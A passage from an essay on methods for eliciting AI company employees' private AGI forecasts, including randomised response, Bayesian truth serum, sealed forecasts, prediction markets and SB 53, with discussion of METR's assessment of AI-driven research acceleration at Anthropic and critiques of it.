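6. Before treating another forecast as confirmation, check whether it has the same source. If a second article cites the same survey, it adds nothing. If a forecasting website moved to 2035 after the survey came out, it adds a little.

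7. Ask whether the decision depends on where in the range the truth lies. Suppose a government must choose whether to prepare now. If preparing early would waste $3 billion should AGI come in 2040, but waiting would cost $10 billion should it come in 2032, then preparing has the smaller worst-case regret. Manski favours this way of choosing because it doesn't require anyone to settle on a single date. The range from step 4 covers only what experts believe, so the government should also try dates outside it, in case the experts are wrong.

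## Ways to bring private forecasts into the open

Statistical corrections rely on guesses about the forecasts of people who don't share them. The alternative is to get company insiders to report their forecasts, which requires protecting them from their employers while letting the employers keep their technical secrets.

### Regular polls of company staff

A company can ask its employees when they expect AI milestones and publish the answers. In June 2026, Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, proposed regular polls of AI company staff. He was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

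Anthropic's August survey of 1,334 employees resembled such a poll, but a single survey can't show how views are changing. A regular poll also makes it harder to hide bad news. In Dye's model, a company can stay silent because outsiders aren't sure it has any news. If the company had promised quarterly polls, outsiders would know the results existed, and skipping a poll would look suspicious.

A company that surveyed its own staff would still choose the questions and count the answers. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its framing, its coarse answer options and its sample of 16. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6% of the sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

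An outside organisation could run the poll instead. It would write the questions, send each employee a single-use link, and agree in advance to publish the results whatever they were. The company would have to supply a staff list and promise not to punish anyone for answering. Removing names may still not keep the answers anonymous. If only 30 people have used an unreleased model, a manager could probably work out who gave an unusual answer.

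### Answers that hide the person's view

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even if their employer sees every answer. In one version, each employee flips a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully.

Suppose the question is whether AI will match top experts by the end of 2027, and 70% say yes. About 50% of all employees said yes because their coin came up heads. The other 20% came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is 20/50, or 40%. If Y is the share who say yes, then:

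true share = 2Y − 1

In this example, a "yes" raises the probability that an employee expects the milestone from 40% to only 57%. A "no" reveals that the employee doesn't expect it, because only someone who got tails and doesn't expect the milestone would say "no". At a company that dislikes sceptics, employees who get heads should therefore answer "no" instead. If either answer could cause trouble, employees who get heads can flip again to decide which to give.

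The coin makes the result less precise, so the poll in this example needs 3.5 times as many people to be as precise as a direct question. With 1,334 answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points instead of 2.6. With 16 answers, it is about 45, so the method is useless for a small team.

Repeating the poll weakens the protection. An employee who expects the milestone says yes every time, while one who doesn't would need five heads in a row to say yes in five polls, a 1 in 32 chance. If each poll uses a fresh flip, five yeses would mean a 96% chance that the employee expects the milestone. Employees could reuse their first flip, but then anyone who changed their answer would reveal that they had been telling the truth all along.

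Some employees may also ignore the coin toss. If 10% say "no" whatever the result, the share of yeses falls from 70% to 63%, and the formula gives an estimate of 26% instead of 40%. If the same 10% said "no" to a direct question, the estimate would be 36%. Randomised response is therefore worth using only if it gets many more people to answer honestly than a direct question would.

### Asking what colleagues will say

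Protection alone doesn't give anyone a reason to answer carefully, and nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until then. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers immediately, which he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

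score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / typical predicted share)

The typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone at a large company starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of staff expect AGI by 2030. An employee who expects it takes this as evidence for the higher figure, and predicts that 50% of colleagues expect it too. A sceptic predicts that 33% do. Each therefore thinks their own view is more common than the other group predicts, and expects to score best by stating it.

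| Employee's real view | Expected score for saying "yes" | Expected score for saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI by 2030 | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Doesn't expect it | −0.28 | +0.05 |

These scores depend on everyone else answering honestly. The method could fail if a group agreed to lie, or if employees began with very different ideas of what their colleagues think. No affordable bonus would outweigh the shares an engineer could lose, so the method also requires anonymity.

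Staff's predictions of their colleagues' views are useful even if nobody is paid for them. If 60% of a company's staff expected AGI by 2030 but most guessed that only 30% did, people would probably be hiding their views from each other. Caviola and Saad found a smaller gap among AI experts, but couldn't tell whether they had recruited enthusiasts. A poll that most of a company's staff answered would largely avoid that problem.

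### Sealed forecasts

An employee who can't publish a forecast now could prove later that they had made it. They would run the text of the forecast through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publish the code. Once the forecast was no longer sensitive, they would release the text, and anyone could check that it produced the same code. The text should include some random characters. Otherwise, an outsider could uncover the forecast by running a guess for every year from 2027 to 2100 through the function and seeing which one matched the published code.

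The obvious way to cheat with sealed forecasts is to seal one for each possible year and open only the one that comes true. A trustee could prevent this by accepting only one forecast per person and opening them all on a fixed date.

Buck and Anders put insiders' advantage at about 2.5 months, which suggests that sealing forecasts for a year would protect most secrets. But it could also make the forecasts useless as warnings. If AI matched top experts in late 2027, forecasts sealed in January 2027 would be opened too late to act on. Buck and Anders note that two months of information could matter far more when AI is improving very quickly. A trustee could reduce the problem by publishing the median immediately and keeping only the names and reasoning sealed.

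Sealed forecasts would also let researchers compare insiders' accuracy with outsiders' on the same questions. If Daniel Kokotajlo had sealed his forecasts while he worked at OpenAI, the public could now see how they changed once he had access to its secrets.

### Prediction markets open to insiders

A company could let its staff trade in an official prediction market and publish the prices without the traders' names. Employees with relevant knowledge would profit by trading on it, which would move prices towards what they expect. Google's internal markets in the 2000s were fairly accurate, but economists who studied them found that prices were too optimistic about Google, especially when new employees traded.

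Outsiders may refuse to trade against people who know more than they do, so the organisers might have to subsidise the market. Robin Hanson designed an automated trader that always offers a price and can lose only a limited amount. On a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, it can lose at most b × ln 2, where b is an amount the organisers choose. If b is $10,000, the organisers pay at most about $6,900 for the information.

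A prediction market for Anthropic employees would work best for short-range questions, such as how an unreleased model will score by the end of the year. But an employee who can influence the result could bet on a delay and then cause one. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, the market's prices could also reveal information that affects the value of the shares, so the company's lawyers would probably allow only small stakes or play money. Unofficial trading is no substitute, because employees can be fired for it, as one at OpenAI was.

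### What the law reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also report on risks from models they use internally. According to Buck and Anders, these reports are due every three months.

The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require companies to report when they expect AGI or how likely they think it is. A company might include a forecast when explaining a catastrophic risk, but a company that expected rapid progress and judged its models safe would have nothing in particular to report. The public also can't obtain the reports on internal use through a records request.

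SB 53's whistleblower rules have similar limits. They protect employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The report must go to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, so the rules wouldn't protect an engineer who told a journalist that AGI was likely by 2028. US securities law protects people who tell the regulator about misleading statements, so it could cover someone who reported that a company's private forecast contradicted what it had told investors.

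Legislators could require each large developer to give a regulator its probabilities for a few defined milestones every quarter, and the regulator could publish them after a delay. If a high probability triggered expensive precautions, companies would report low ones. A better law would impose no duties based on the reported probabilities, and would punish a company only for concealing a forecast it was using internally.

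### An outside evaluator inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of giving an outsider access to a company's private evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

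METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove confidential information from the published text. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

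Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Scores from later unreleased models were important evidence because they made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, and one said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

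METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had said in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. One leading indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two".

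Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the argument. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report anyway. Anthropic refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, same title).

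Confidential access would let the committee judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing that evidence to rival companies. The committee would probably need technical advisers, though, and each additional person who sees the evidence makes a leak more likely.

### How forecasters responded

In August 2026, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast at the AI Futures Project, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's report, the whole team moved its forecast to 2027. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

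Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched this speed-up. In the median run, a superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team described its analysis of why the earlier model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

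Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and computing power matter equally, researchers would have to work at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast. Cotra settled on a higher figure because new ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up.

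This was close to what Anthropic's staff had reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate in October was that AI made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Why Tadepalli thinks people updated too far

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, which reveals little about how soon AI will master everything else. Even a superhuman AI researcher might struggle to get the data it needs in other fields. METR's report gives people who already expected this kind of delay no reason to change their minds.

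He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Anthropic had good reason to expand its experiment compute as its researchers became more productive. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

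Tadepalli also finds the Slack polls implausible. He had earlier calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, less than the 12 times that staff reported, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. On the same assumptions, that implies researchers work only about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

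The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answers came from a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true boost at Anthropic was larger. His numbers also don't fully account for METR's findings. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below its 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli can be right about the causes only if AI helped noticeably more than the OpenAI survey implies or the acceleration is near the low end of METR's range.

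Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although its research automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI-driven research were already decisive, Anthropic should be pulling ahead. He admits that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

His objections are stronger against the forecast of AI that beats top experts at everything than against that of a superhuman AI researcher. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, so its findings may not apply to messier work, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An acceleration at Anthropic is a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner. Expecting the same for all white-collar work requires a further assumption, which METR didn't test.

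### Would publication feed a race?

Fear of a race is a better reason for hiding technical methods than for hiding forecast dates. The case for hiding a measured speed-up falls somewhere in between, because another company that learns that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace may spend more of its own computing power on automated research.

Publication can also strengthen the case for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to argue for an industry-wide pause, and White says Dario Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier" because progress was speeding up. On the secrecy itself, Byrne says Anthropic's reasoning adds to the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Publishing forecast dates and overall rates of progress seems worth the risk, while sharing the methods only with confidential readers.

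### Answers given for effect

Staff may answer differently once they know politicians and investors will read the results. Employees who want regulation could give earlier dates, and those who fear it could give later ones. Even a long delay before publication may not prevent this. In 1993, the US Federal Reserve began releasing full transcripts of its policy meetings with a five-year delay, and economists who compared the records found that members openly disagreed less often afterwards.

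Anonymity protects an individual's reputation but doesn't stop employees from trying to move the average. Better questions can help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong a claim a casual "4x" can be. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Asking employees what they would trade for AI, as OpenAI did, forces them to consider that comparison.

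Employees can also mislead the public without meaning to. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers overestimated how much AI helped them and took 19% longer when they used it (METR, 2025). The tools have improved a lot since then, but pollsters still need to check employees' answers against measurements. They could include some questions whose answers will be known within months, and see how accurately the staff answer those before relying on their dates for AGI.

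### Blind spots that insiders share

A poll that everyone answered honestly would reveal private forecasts, but those forecasts could still be wrong. Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of US AI companies. They have also heard that OpenAI, while keeping its work on reasoning models secret, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the method.

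Polling several companies would help make up for what each doesn't know about the others, but it wouldn't do much to expose errors in beliefs they all share, such as an assumption that progress in programming will carry over to every other kind of work. Organisers could ask outside experts the same questions and publish the two sets of answers separately, so that readers could see where the groups disagree.

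Publishing insiders' forecasts also doesn't guarantee that anyone will believe them. Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings should not have surprised people, because employees had been saying loudly that their private information suggested short timelines. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that its research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. Many forecasters revised their timelines only after an outside organisation examined the company's data and reached a similar conclusion.
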